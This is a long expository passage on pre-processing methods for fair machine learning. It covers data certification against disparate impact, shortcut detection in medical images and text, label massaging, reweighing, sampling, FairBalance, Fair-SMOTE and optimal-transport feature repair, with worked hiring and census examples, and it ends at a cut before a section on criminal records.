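Suppose every man in a dataset either has a degree and applied for a board job, or has no degree and applied for a healthcare job. Every woman either has a degree and applied for a healthcare job, or has no degree and applied for a board job. All four combinations are equally common, so neither column predicts sex on its own. If Bob used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a separate score for each column, it would give everyone the same score. Its balanced error rate would be 0.5, and Bob would certify the data. But a decision tree that splits on one column and then the other would identify everyone's sex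 correctly, and Alice could use such a tree to hire every man and no women.

Feldman and colleagues point out that better learning algorithms make subtle discrimination easier but also make the test more sensitive. The added sensitivity helps only if Bob's predictor is at least as capable as Alice's model. Data certified using the best predictor of 2015 could fail the same test with a later one.

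They tested the certificate on the scores of 118 firefighters who took the New Haven promotion exams, 1,000 German credit records and the US census extract. For each dataset, they compared the original with 20 versions altered to varying degrees to hide group membership. Apart from a few borderline cases, which they attribute to error in estimating β, no model trained on certified data broke the 80% rule. This is encouraging but limited evidence for a claim about every model, because they used only three fairly simple learning methods and first removed all columns with unordered categories. In the census data, this removed occupation and the column containing "husband" and "wife", two of the most likely proxies.

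The certificate also assumes that the trainer does not use the protected attribute. If Alice adds the sex column back, or buys a file that reveals the applicants' sex, she can hire all the men and none of the women, however well the other features pass the test. Feldman and colleagues assume that Alice is not secretly using the attribute, but admit that her lying about it might be more plausible and would be much harder to detect.

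Failing the test is less informative than passing it. A failure means that some model could produce a large disparity from these features, as the predictor of sex would if an employer used it to decide whom to hire. But a real model has a different purpose and may ignore the features that reveal sex. An employer that rents screening software could run the test on its own applicants without the vendor's help, if it knew their sex and which information the software uses. A convincing pass would show that the hidden model could produce only a limited disparity among similar applicants.

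### Images and text

Proxies are harder to find in images and text, which have no column called "relationship" or "job type". The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a model trained on skin pictures from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic's pictures often included rulers, which doctors use to track tumour growth, and the clinics used different cameras. A model can learn to associate rulers and certain cameras with cancer. Researchers call this a shortcut because it helps with the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

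Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for shortcuts before anyone trains the medical model. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which handled only images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool calculates two scores for each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a picture. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or text. Both use a form of mutual information. An attribute is most dangerous when both scores are high, because a model can then infer it and use it to predict the label.

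Detectability is close to Bob's test. To measure it, the researchers split the data into parts, train a predictor of the attribute on all but one part, and apply it to the part they left out, repeating this until every record has a prediction. However, the disease itself may reveal the attribute. If malignant growths are more common in older patients, a predictor could guess age partly by recognising cancer. Where the label affects the data in this way, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate predictor for each label, so that differences between benign and malignant cases can't help.

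They applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing information:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size ranked highest, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera produced the picture. The researchers had resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions, but the predictor could still infer the original size. Someone who had checked only sex and skin colour would have missed the most likely shortcuts.

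In this collection, skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict whether a growth was malignant, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. The model could still be less accurate for some skin colours, for instance if very few of its training pictures showed them.

In doctors' notes, the medical specialty can carry information about a patient's race and sex. Drenkow and colleagues examined 5,201 short passages that experts had labelled for stigmatizing language about patients. In two of the three tasks, specialty was more useful for predicting the label than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relies on specialty could therefore produce large disparities by race and sex without inferring either directly.

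To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, the researchers add an easily detected artificial mark to the data and choose how useful it is for prediction. They train a model on the marked data, then test it on data where the mark points to the wrong answer. When the mark was about as useful as the year or image size, the model's AUC fell by roughly 0.2. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This drop is a worst case for the models they tried, not a proven limit for all models.

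Utility also depends on the label being predicted. A hospital that knows its data will be used to diagnose skin cancer can rank the likely shortcuts, but a data producer who doesn't know what consumers will predict can rely only on detectability. An attribute that is useless for predicting one label may be very useful for another. In either case, someone must have recorded the attribute, and experts still have to decide whether a high-scoring one is a flaw or a legitimate medical sign.

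The strength of the predictor matters here too. Drenkow and colleagues compared six kinds of predictor on records of 34,386 intensive care patients and found that detectability varied between them, but more powerful predictors did not always detect more. They suggest using several. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for medical images, combines many detection methods. It analyses embeddings, the lists of numbers a pretrained model produces to summarise each image. In one set of 1,491 chest X-rays, the embeddings of men and women were almost completely separable.

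In the toolkit's tests on artificial data, three of twelve methods detected a signal when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to detect a signal eliminated these false alarms, but would also have missed the weakest real signal, which only five detected. This rule may be a sensible compromise for a hospital deciding which shortcuts to investigate, but it is a poor basis for certifying that data contain no group information, because a later model might find a signal that most of the methods missed.

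## Changing labels, weights and samples

Deleting proxies costs accuracy because the features that reveal the protected attribute are often ones that a model needs. Kamiran and Calders developed three methods that leave the features alone. An employer can change some of the recorded outcomes, give some records more weight than others, or copy some records and drop others. Each method brings the parity difference in the training data to zero. This is what they do to the ten job applicants:

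| Applicant | Job type | Outcome | Score | Outcome after massaging | Weight | Copies after preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native man, high school | Board | Hired | 98% | Hired | 0.75 | 1 |
| Native man, university | Board | Hired | 89% | Hired | 0.75 | 1 |
| Native man, high school | Board | Hired | 98% | Hired | 0.75 | 1 |
| Non-native man, high school | Healthcare | Hired | 69% | **Rejected** | 0.75 | 0 |
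| Non-native man, university | Healthcare | Rejected | 30% | Rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Non-native woman, university | Education | Rejected | 2% | Rejected | 0.67 | 1 |
| Native woman, high school | Education | Rejected | 40% | **Hired** | 0.67 | 0 |
| Native woman, no degree | Healthcare | Hired | 76% | Hired | 1.5 | 2 |
| Non-native woman, university | Education | Rejected | 2% | Rejected | 0.67 | 1 |
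| Native woman, high school | Board | Hired | 93% | Hired | 1.5 | 1 |

The score is each person's estimated chance of being hired. Kamiran and Calders calculated it with naive Bayes, a simple classifier they trained on the same ten records.

### Massaging

Massaging means changing labels. The employer relabels some rejected women as hired and the same number of hired men as rejected, so the total number of hires stays the same. The number of pairs to swap is:

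M = parity difference × number of women × number of men ÷ total number of people

For the ten applicants, this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1. For the census extract it is 2,106, which means changing 4,212 labels, or 8.6% of the total.

The employer picks the rejected women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest. In the table, these are the woman who scored 40% and the man who scored 69%. After the employer swaps their labels, three of the five men and three of the five women count as hired.

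This choice depends on a theory of how discrimination happens. Žliobaitė and colleagues suppose that a manager first judges each candidate's qualifications objectively, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women. The bias then changes the outcome only for people near the threshold, so borderline labels are the most likely to be wrong. If a manager instead refused to consider any woman for certain jobs, the strongest women would be wrongly rejected too, and massaging might relabel the wrong people.

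The scores come from biased records. Massaging compares women only with other women, so a penalty that applied equally to all women would do no harm, but penalties linked to job type or ethnicity affect the order. Both non-native women scored 2%, and the man who lost his "hired" label was also non-native. After the swap, all six native applicants count as hired and none of the four non-native applicants do. The swap removes the gap in hiring rates between men and women but widens the gap by ethnicity from 58 percentage points to 100.

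### The objection to changing labels

Kamiran and Calders themselves call massaging "rather intrusive". The non-native man got a healthcare job, but the treated data record that he didn't. There is also a legal objection. Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Mitigation Methods*, describe a recruitment model that selects four of ten men and two of ten women for interview before treatment, and three of each afterwards. They regard selecting the extra woman because of her sex as positive discrimination. British law generally forbids this, with a narrow exception for "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage. American law has allowed it in some circumstances, but it is heavily disputed there.

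One reply is that massaging changes only a copy of the records used for training, so nobody loses a job, and the resulting model can apply one rule to everyone without knowing their sex. Kamiran and Calders add that anti-discrimination laws govern future decisions. In their view, an employer that knows its records are discriminatory would break the law by training an ordinary model on them.

The reply works well for the people in the old records but less well for future applicants. The treated model will reject some men whom an untreated model would have selected, because someone changed labels according to sex. Waller and colleagues see a risk of positive discrimination in any method that uses protected attributes, though they consider it greatest when someone changes a model's decisions directly. Giving records different weights has the same problem, although it doesn't falsify anyone's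 history.

An employer could also justify each changed label individually. Kamiran and Calders discuss a method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini that finds people who were treated differently from similar people in the other group, and relabels them until the decisions are consistent. They think the resulting data is probably preferable legally because fewer unexplained inconsistencies remain, but they are unsure whether a model trained on it would be free of discrimination.

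### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every label as it is. Each combination of group and label gets a weight, which is the share of records it would have if sex and hiring were independent, divided by the share it actually has. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got a job, so hired women would make up 30% of the records under independence. They actually make up 20%:

weight of a hired woman = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 0.2 = 1.5

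The same calculation gives a weight of 0.67 for a rejected woman, 0.75 for a hired man and 2 for a rejected man. The two hired women now count as three people, and so do the four hired men. The three rejected women count as two people, and so does the one rejected man, so the weighted hiring rate is 60% for both sexes.

The formula simplifies to the overall rate of an outcome divided by its rate within the group. In the census extract, 23.9% of all people and 10.9% of women have a high income, so each high-income woman gets a weight of about 2.19. A high-income man gets 0.79, a low-income woman 0.85 and a low-income man 1.09.

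During training, the weights determine how much each mistake counts. Wrongly rejecting a hired woman counts twice as much as wrongly rejecting a hired man. Reweighing needs no ranking, so the employer doesn't have to guess who was wronged. But it assumes that the whole gap in outcomes should be removed. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tests what happens when the gap isn't due to bias, using artificial data in which the groups have different rates of positive outcomes. With all six classifiers tested, including logistic regression, the group with the lower rate received more positive predictions and fewer of its true positives were missed, but the other group could be underestimated. A similar pattern appeared in real data.

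In later comparisons, including *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) and *Where to Intervene?*, reweighing was among the most dependable pre-processing methods. But it works only if the trainer uses the weights. A data producer can send them in an extra column, but a consumer who ignores that column trains on the original data. Some training software doesn't accept weights.

Even if the trainer is willing to use the weights, they may have little effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), point out that such networks can often classify every training record correctly, and that developers commonly keep training them after that point. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights then fades as training continues, according to Xu, Ye and Ruan in *Understanding the role of importance weighting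 for deep learning* (2021). This makes sense, because a larger penalty for mistakes matters less when the network no longer makes any. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that two common training techniques, L2 regularization and batch normalization, partly restore the effect. The trainer controls both, so a data producer can't rely on them.

### Sampling

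Sampling builds the weights into the data by copying and dropping records. The original table has two hired women, three rejected women, four hired men and one rejected man. The treated data should have three hired and two rejected people of each sex, so the employer copies one hired woman's record and one rejected man's, and drops one rejected woman's and one hired man's.

Uniform sampling chooses records at random within each combination, so two people following the same procedure can end up with different data. Preferential sampling chooses the borderline cases, for the same reason as massaging. It copies the lowest-scoring hired woman and the only rejected man, and drops the highest-scoring rejected woman and the lowest-scoring hired man.

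The trainer needs no special software for this and can't overlook the treatment by ignoring a column. However, they could undo part of it by removing duplicate records, a routine step in cleaning data. The same difficulty may arise with large neural networks as before, since two copies of a record affect the training objective as much as one record with a weight of 2.

All these methods need the labels as well as the protected attribute. The credit bureau in McNamara and colleagues' scheme couldn't use any of them, because the bank doesn't share its repayment records.

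### Equal data can still produce an unequal model

Suppose the employment bureau trains the crude model from before on each treated version of the table. The model looks only at job type and predicts the more common outcome for each type:

| Training data | Gap by sex in the data | Gap by ethnicity in the data | Gap by sex in the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 points | 58 points | 60 points |
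| Massaged | 0 | 100 points | 40 points |
| Reweighed | 0 | 70 points | 60 points |
| Preferentially sampled | 0 | 100 points | 40 or 60 points |

The last entry has two values because healthcare has two hired and two rejected records, so the gap depends on how the model breaks the tie.

Reweighing doesn't change this model. All three education applicants are women who were rejected, so no choice of weights can make hiring the more common outcome for education jobs. The weights make sex and hiring independent overall, but job type still predicts hiring, and women and men still apply for different jobs. This example is extreme, with only ten records and one feature, but it shows that a model trained on data with no disparity can still produce one, even when the trainer uses the treated data as intended.

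### What parity costs in accuracy

Imagine a model that predicts every label in the original data correctly. Its predictions have the same parity difference as the data. To reduce the difference without changing the total number of favourable predictions, someone would have to swap pairs of predictions just as massaging swaps pairs of labels, and each swap would turn two correct predictions into mistakes. Kamiran and Calders prove that no better trade-off is possible for such a model:

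loss of accuracy = 2 × share of women × share of men × reduction in parity difference

In the census extract, a third of the people are women and the difference is 19.45 points, so removing it entirely lowers accuracy by about 8.6 points. Changing predictions only for the smaller group loses less accuracy, but it changes the total number of positive predictions. Predicting a high income for another 3,149 women would close the gap and lower accuracy by about 6.4 points. Kamiran and Calders keep the total fixed because a bank has only so much to lend and a university only so many places.

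Real models lose less accuracy because some of their predictions are already wrong. If a model is right 86% of the time and someone changes 100 of its predictions at random, about 86 changes introduce a mistake and 14 fix one. The net loss is about 72 correct predictions instead of 100. In general, the actual loss is the loss in the formula multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1).

Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy even less. If the model gives someone a 55% chance of a high income, changing that prediction to "low" has a 55% chance of creating a mistake and a 45% chance of correcting one, so the expected loss is a tenth of a correct prediction. The loss per change grows as the uncertain cases run out. Kamiran and Calders did not derive a formula for this, but in the census data they found that using scores to choose which predictions to change reduced accuracy considerably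 less than choosing them at random.

These calculations let a model use sex when it makes a decision, which pre-processing is meant to avoid. They also measure accuracy against the recorded labels. If some of those labels are discriminatory, part of the lost accuracy is disagreement with unfair decisions. Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on accuracy is debatable in that case.

### The original experiments

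Kamiran and Calders tested five versions of their methods with five classifiers. On the census extract, preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's parity difference from 16.48 points to 3.32, while its accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

The loss of 1.75 points is smaller than the formula gives for random changes, which would lower accuracy by about 4.2 points for the same reduction in disparity in a model that starts at the same accuracy. A useless model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time and have no disparity. The treated tree kept most of its accuracy advantage over that model.

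Another classifier predicts the most common label among the seven most similar people in the training data. Preferential sampling reduced its disparity from 17.93 points to 0.11. Massaging and preferential sampling generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity. Reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse, probably because they don't concentrate on the borderline cases.

The treatment had more effect on classifiers that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees, which lost more disparity and more accuracy than naive Bayes did. Kamiran and Calders confirmed the pattern by varying the number of similar people that the second classifier consulted after massaging. As they raised it from 1 to 19, which makes the classifier less sensitive, both accuracy and disparity rose. A data producer who doesn't know which classifier a customer will use therefore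 can't say in advance how much disparity will remain.

### Relabelling within explanatory groups

The basic methods remove the whole gap between men's and women's rates. Žliobaitė and colleagues adapted massaging and preferential sampling to remove only the part that a legitimate feature doesn't explain. They split the data by that feature, take the average of the men's and women's rates in each subset as the target, and change borderline records until both sexes reach it.

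In their example of medicine and computer science, the target admission rates are 20% and 40%. For medicine, this means relabelling 40 rejected women as admitted and 10 admitted men as rejected. For computer science, it means relabelling 10 rejected women as admitted and 40 admitted men as rejected. Only the explained gap of 12 percentage points then remains. Ordinary massaging would change 220 labels instead of 100 and bring the overall admission rates for women and men to 30%.

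They tested this on census data, treating each feature in turn as the explanation for the gap between men and women. Ordinary massaging and preferential sampling overcorrected for several features, including age, working hours and marital status, so that men did worse than comparable women. The adapted methods almost always brought the unexplained gap close to zero, and accuracy fell by at most 5%. These methods worked less well on the Dutch census, where the features have weaker links to sex.

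Žliobaitė and colleagues handled several explanatory features at once by automatically grouping similar people, leaving out features closely tied to sex, such as occupation and marital status. In their earlier survey, Waller and colleagues ask which expert should choose the explanatory features and note that the expert's bias or mistakes could affect the choice.

### Weights for equalized odds

The methods so far aim for equal rates of favourable outcomes. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) instead uses weights to pursue equalized odds. This assumes that the labels are correct, which is more plausible for loan repayment records than for hiring decisions.

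FairBalance gives each person a weight equal to the size of their group divided by the number of people in that group with the same label. A hired woman in the table gets 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 and a rejected woman gets 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67. A hired man gets 1.25 and the rejected man gets 5. Hired and rejected people then have equal total weight within each sex, whereas reweighing kept the overall split of 60% hired and 40% rejected.

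Yu and colleagues prove that this weighting equalizes one summary of a model's mistakes across groups on the training data. Logistic regression normally includes a constant term, which makes the weighted errors add up to zero after training. Yu and colleagues assume that this also holds within each group. Since hired and rejected people have equal total weight, their two average scores must then add up to 1 in every group. The average odds difference, the mean of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, is therefore zero when calculated from the scores.

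This falls short of equalized odds because the two gaps can cancel out. Suppose hired men score 0.9 on average and rejected men 0.1, while hired women score 0.6 and rejected women 0.4. Both pairs add up to 1, but the model is much worse at distinguishing hired women from rejected women than it is for men.

The proof also concerns scores, and people are affected by yes-or-no decisions. Yu and colleagues tested logistic regression on eight datasets, splitting each one at random 30 times. On two of them, the typical results for decisions were very different:

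| Dataset | Measure | Untreated | Reweighing | FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census extract | Accuracy | 85% | 84% | 81% |
| | Largest average odds difference | 14 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| Credit card default | Accuracy | 81% | 81% | 69% |
| | Largest average odds difference | 6 points | 5 points | 13 points |

The groups combine sex with race in the census data and with age in the credit data. In the credit data, the difference in scores shrank from 8 points to 1, as the theory predicts, but the decisions became less accurate and less equal. This is probably because most of these customers did not default, so giving both outcomes equal weight lowers the scores of people who would repay. Many of them end up close to the cut-off, where small differences between groups change decisions.

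### Synthetic records for small groups

Weighting or copying records can only emphasise people who are already in the data. If a group is small, the model may rely on the peculiarities of a few heavily weighted individuals. SMOTE, a widely used alternative, creates synthetic people. It takes a real record, picks one of the records most like it and creates a new record between the two. For example, it might combine a 30-year-old with ten years of education and a 40-year-old with fourteen to create a 35-year-old with twelve.

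Developers often use SMOTE to even out the numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels, which can worsen disparities. In the census extract, most people with high incomes are men. Adding high-income records with the same proportions of men and women until they make up half the data would raise the share of men with high incomes from 30.4% to about 58%, and the share of women from 10.9% to about 28%. The gap would grow from 19 percentage points to 30. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) reports that all four balancing techniques it tested increased bias.

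The paper proposes Fair-SMOTE, which creates synthetic records until every combination of group and label is equally common. This gives the same balance as FairBalance without requiring the trainer to use weights. But balancing the census extract by sex would take about 21,000 synthetic records of high-income women, all derived from fewer than 1,800 real ones. The method assumes that a person with characteristics between those of two real people is plausible and would have had the same outcome. That is doubtful if, for example, a job requires a licence that only one of them has.

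In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Fair-SMOTE's extra computation brought little benefit. On the census data, it had the same accuracy as FairBalance and a slightly larger average odds difference, and it took 143 seconds, compared with about one second for FairBalance.

Reweighing and synthetic records also can't help when a group has no successful examples in the data. Neither of the two non-native women in the hiring table got a job. Reweighing by both sex and ethnicity would mean dividing by zero, and SMOTE would have no record of a successful non-native woman to build on. The bureau would have to relabel one of the two, or find records of non-native women whom other employers had hired.

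## Changing the features

Reweighing had no effect on the crude hiring model because women and men still applied for different jobs, and the model could still use that difference. Repair changes the features until they have the same distribution in every group, and leaves the labels alone. The best-known method, Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover, repairs one feature at a time and works only on numbers and ordered categories.

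### Matching people by rank

If the feature is a test score, the repair has three steps:

1. Rank everyone within their own group, so that each person has a percentile among women or among men.
2. For each percentile, look up the score of a person in that position in each group.
3. Replace those scores with their median. With two groups, this is the midpoint.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores that follow normal distributions. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75:

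| Percentile within group | Woman's score | Man's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | 450 | 350 | 400 |
| 50th | 550 | 400 | 475 |
| 84th | 650 | 450 | 550 |
| 97.7th | 750 | 500 | 625 |

The paper's caption puts the people in the last row at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is about the 97.7th. At the 95th percentile, the woman would have about 714, the man 482, and both would get 598 after the repair.

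The order within each group stays the same, so a model can still rank stronger people above weaker people of the same sex. But a man and a woman who started with the same score now have different scores. A man with 500 moves up to 625, while a woman with 500 moves down to about 438, because she is only at the 31st percentile among women. This makes sense if the gap between the groups comes from a biased test. If the scores measure ability accurately, the repair hides a real difference between these two people.

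Real datasets don't have someone at every percentile, so Feldman and colleagues divide each group into as many bands as the smallest group has members. With ten women and 1,000 men, each band would contain one woman and 100 men, and all 101 would get the same score. A small group therefore makes the repaired feature much coarser for everyone.

### Partial repair

Full repair can remove information that a model needs, so Feldman and colleagues also let the user move each score only part of the way. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how far:

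partly repaired score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × fully repaired score

The repair ranges from none at λ = 0 to complete at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5, and the gap between the group averages falls from 150 points to 75.

The method is a simple case of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. On a single scale, one way to do this is to keep everyone in order, as matching by rank does. The average distance moved is then called the earth mover's distance, and is about 150 points for the two sets of test scores. Feldman and colleagues prove that their median distribution has the smallest possible total distance from the groups, and that partial repair moves each group the fraction λ of the way to it.

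Del Barrio and colleagues minimize squared distances instead. Their target, called a Wasserstein barycentre, is a kind of average distribution in which larger groups count for more. If three quarters of the test takers were men, the repaired average would be 437.5 instead of 475. Del Barrio and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy the best possible model can lose, assuming that the chance of a favourable outcome changes gradually as the features change. The limit is lower when the repair changes people's features less, which is a good reason to choose a target close to both groups, although the actual loss may be far below the limit.

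Partial repair can move two groups closer together without making them harder to tell apart. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and women's from 100 to 110. A 90% repair (λ = 0.9) moves men's scores to between 45 and 55 and women's to between 55 and 65, so a model can still identify everyone's sex and accept only women. Even with λ at 0.95, half of each group lies outside the other's range, so a model could produce a parity difference of 50 percentage points.

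Del Barrio and colleagues therefore propose random repair, which gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original. The distributions then differ by at most 1 − λ in total variation distance, which also limits the parity difference of every model that uses the repaired data. If λ is 0.9, the limit is 10 percentage points. The drawback is that records are changed at random, so two people of the same sex with the same original score can have very different scores after the repair.

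### What repair costs

Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the label. On the US census extract, full repair by sex reduced a model's usefulness only from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, where the groups were people under and over 25, usefulness fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than a coin toss. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each dataset's labels relate to its features.

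Even the census result is less impressive than it looks, because the 74% was measured after columns such as occupation and relationship had been removed, as in the tests of the certificate. The two-point loss therefore excludes any accuracy lost by removing those columns.

The models' predictions failed the 80% rule on both datasets before repair and met it afterwards. With some partial repairs, the disadvantaged group received favourable predictions at a higher rate than the advantaged group. Repairing the census data by sex and race together reduced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs. Feldman and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dataset, which leaves enough people in each combined group.

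In *The more the merrier*, a paper on credit scoring, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) warn that full repair greatly weakens any classifier trained on the repaired data. This warning fits the German credit data, which they also use, much better than the census data. *Where to Intervene?* tested the disparate impact remover on synthetic records generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. It found only a limited improvement in fairness, which it attributed to the data not meeting the method's assumptions.

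### Features that reveal the group together

Repairing features one at a time can leave group information in the combinations, like the degrees and job types that revealed everyone's sex only when Bob's predictor used both. Suppose job applicants take a written test and an oral test, and half of each sex score high on each. Every man gets the same result on both tests, and every woman gets opposite results:

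| Written | Oral | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 50% | 0% |
| Low | Low | 50% | 0% |
| High | Low | 0% | 50% |
| Low | High | 0% | 50% |

Scores on each test already have the same distribution for men and women, so the disparate impact remover changes nothing. But the two scores together reveal each person's sex. An employer that used an ordinary rule, such as requiring high scores on both tests, would accept half the men and no women.

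Feldman and colleagues prove that fully repairing a single feature makes the groups indistinguishable on that feature. When there are several features, they repair each one separately, but the proof doesn't extend to combinations of them.

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes the same problem and a solution by Johndrow and Lum, who repair features one after another. They would repair the written score first, then rank each person's oral score only among people of the same sex with the same written score. In the example, every man with a high written score also has a high oral score, so they all tie. The method breaks ties at random, which makes everyone's repaired oral score random. Nobody's sex can then be inferred from the two scores, but the oral score no longer contains any information about the applicants.

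Most real cases are less extreme, but adjusting features in a chain becomes difficult when there are many, because few people share the same values on all the earlier ones. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* itself adjusts each feature separately in its application and accepts that combinations may still reveal the group.

### Repairing features together

Optimal transport can also adjust all the features at once. Del Barrio and colleagues match people in one group with people in the other to minimize the total squared distance between their records. They then replace both records in each pair with a weighted average of the two, so the combinations of features should have the same distribution in both groups.

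Groups of different sizes complicate this. Suppose two women have scores of 10 and 20, and three men have 30, 40 and 50. The closest match pairs the first woman with the first man and half of the second man, and the second woman with the other half and the third man. If each person's new score is halfway between their old score and the average of their matches, the women get about 21.7 and 33.3, and the men get 20, 27.5 and 35. The two groups now have the same average, but no woman has the same score as any man, so a flexible model could still tell the groups apart.

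Del Barrio and colleagues remove the difference completely by splitting each record into several weighted copies, one for each match. Both groups then have the scores 20, 25, 30 and 35, with the same weights. The repair is exact for the data being repaired, but whoever trains the model has to use the weights, as with reweighing. The result also depends on how the user scales the features, because there is no natural way to compare a difference of one year with a difference of one euro.

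*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) tries to make joint repair practical for larger datasets by using flow matching, which trains a neural network to move points gradually from one distribution to another. The method moves the records of every group towards a common barycentre, changing all features together. The paper tests fairness by training logistic regression on the repaired data. This is a fairly weak test, because a decision tree might find remaining combinations of features that logistic regression can't use.

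*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, discusses methods that build a smaller, weighted dataset instead of changing people's features. The new dataset stays close to the original distribution but satisfies demographic parity. It could be useful to a data producer who wants to release fewer records, though again only if the data consumer uses the weights.

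Joint repair covers only the features in the dataset. If a consumer adds another feature, combining it with the repaired ones may reveal the group again. Missing features also make it harder to decide what to repair. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) addresses this second problem for "justifiable fairness", a standard that lets the protected attribute affect outcomes only through features someone has judged legitimate. According to the paper, it is the first work on fair pre-processing when relevant attributes are missing.

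### New applicants need the same repair

A model trained on repaired test scores must also be given repaired scores when it is used. Suppose the model accepts everyone who scores above 550. With repaired scores, it selects about 16% of women and 16% of men. If the employer forgets to repair new applicants' scores, the model selects 50% of women and about 0.1% of men. Repairing the training data then achieves nothing, because the original scores still contain the disparity.

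The data producer therefore depends on whoever operates the model to pass every new record through the repair. The operator must know each person's group to do this, because a score of 500 becomes 625 for a man and 438 for a woman. Repair therefore loses the legal advantage of using the protected attribute only to prepare the training data. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to adjust employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so an employer that repaired applicants' scores by sex would break the law.

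Feldman and colleagues point out that the repair can use another attribute that correlates with the protected one. Their example is a Texas law that admitted the top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas. A university that ranks applicants within their schools doesn't need to know anyone's race. However, this removes only the differences between schools, so racial differences within a school remain.

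Joint repair matches the people in a particular dataset, so it has no repaired values for a new applicant whose features differ from everyone else's, and calculating the match again for each applicant would be slow. In *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) solve this by fitting a smooth function for each group. The function gives people in the original data their repaired values and fills in the values between them, while preserving a version of rank order that works for several features. The operator then repairs a new applicant's features by applying the function for that applicant's group.

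De-Diego and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and German credit records. They assume that new applicants resemble the original ones, so a recruitment drive that brings in different people could make the repair inaccurate. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) makes a similar assumption when it designs a repair on a small research dataset and applies it to a larger archive.

De-Diego and colleagues recommend changing the data because the decision algorithm is often "unknown and inaccessible". Their method can be used without access to the model's internals, but only by someone who controls the data that goes into it.

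If the inputs have the same joint distribution in both groups, any fixed rule will select both groups at the same rate, even if the rule was learned from untreated data. An employer could therefore, in principle, get equal selection rates from a vendor's closed model by repairing applicants' records before submitting them. Repairing the training data as well mainly helps the model stay accurate on repaired inputs.

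In practice, the employer would need to know everyone's group and repair every feature the software uses, including any that the vendor adds from other sources. Screening software also reads résumés, and neither rank matching nor taking a weighted average of two résumés produces a usable one.

### Optimized pre-processing

Matching by rank does not explicitly limit how much a person's record can change. In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), Calmon, Wei and colleagues set such a limit and use optimization to find the best changes within it. Their method can change labels as well as features.

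The treatment is a random mapping. For each combination of group, features and label, it gives the probabilities of replacing the features and label with every possible alternative. A young man with no previous crimes who reoffended might keep his record with one probability, become middle-aged with another, and have the reoffence erased with a third. His group stays the same. The program chooses the probabilities to solve this problem:

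- **Minimize** the difference between the original and treated distributions of features and labels.
- **Limit disparity:** for every pair of groups and each outcome, the ratio of their rates may differ from 1 by at most ε (epsilon).
- **Limit changes to individuals:** for every combination of group, features and label, the expected cost of the changes may be at most c.

When ε is 0.25, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes must be at least 80% of the other group's, as under the 80% rule. But the limit also applies to unfavourable outcomes, so nobody can pass by counting only the outcome with the better ratio.

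Without the limit on individual changes, the program could achieve perfect parity by replacing every record with a random one from the whole population. The overall distribution would stay the same, but the records would no longer describe the people they belonged to.

The user sets the penalty for each change. For many common measures of the difference between distributions, the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

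### Treating criminal records

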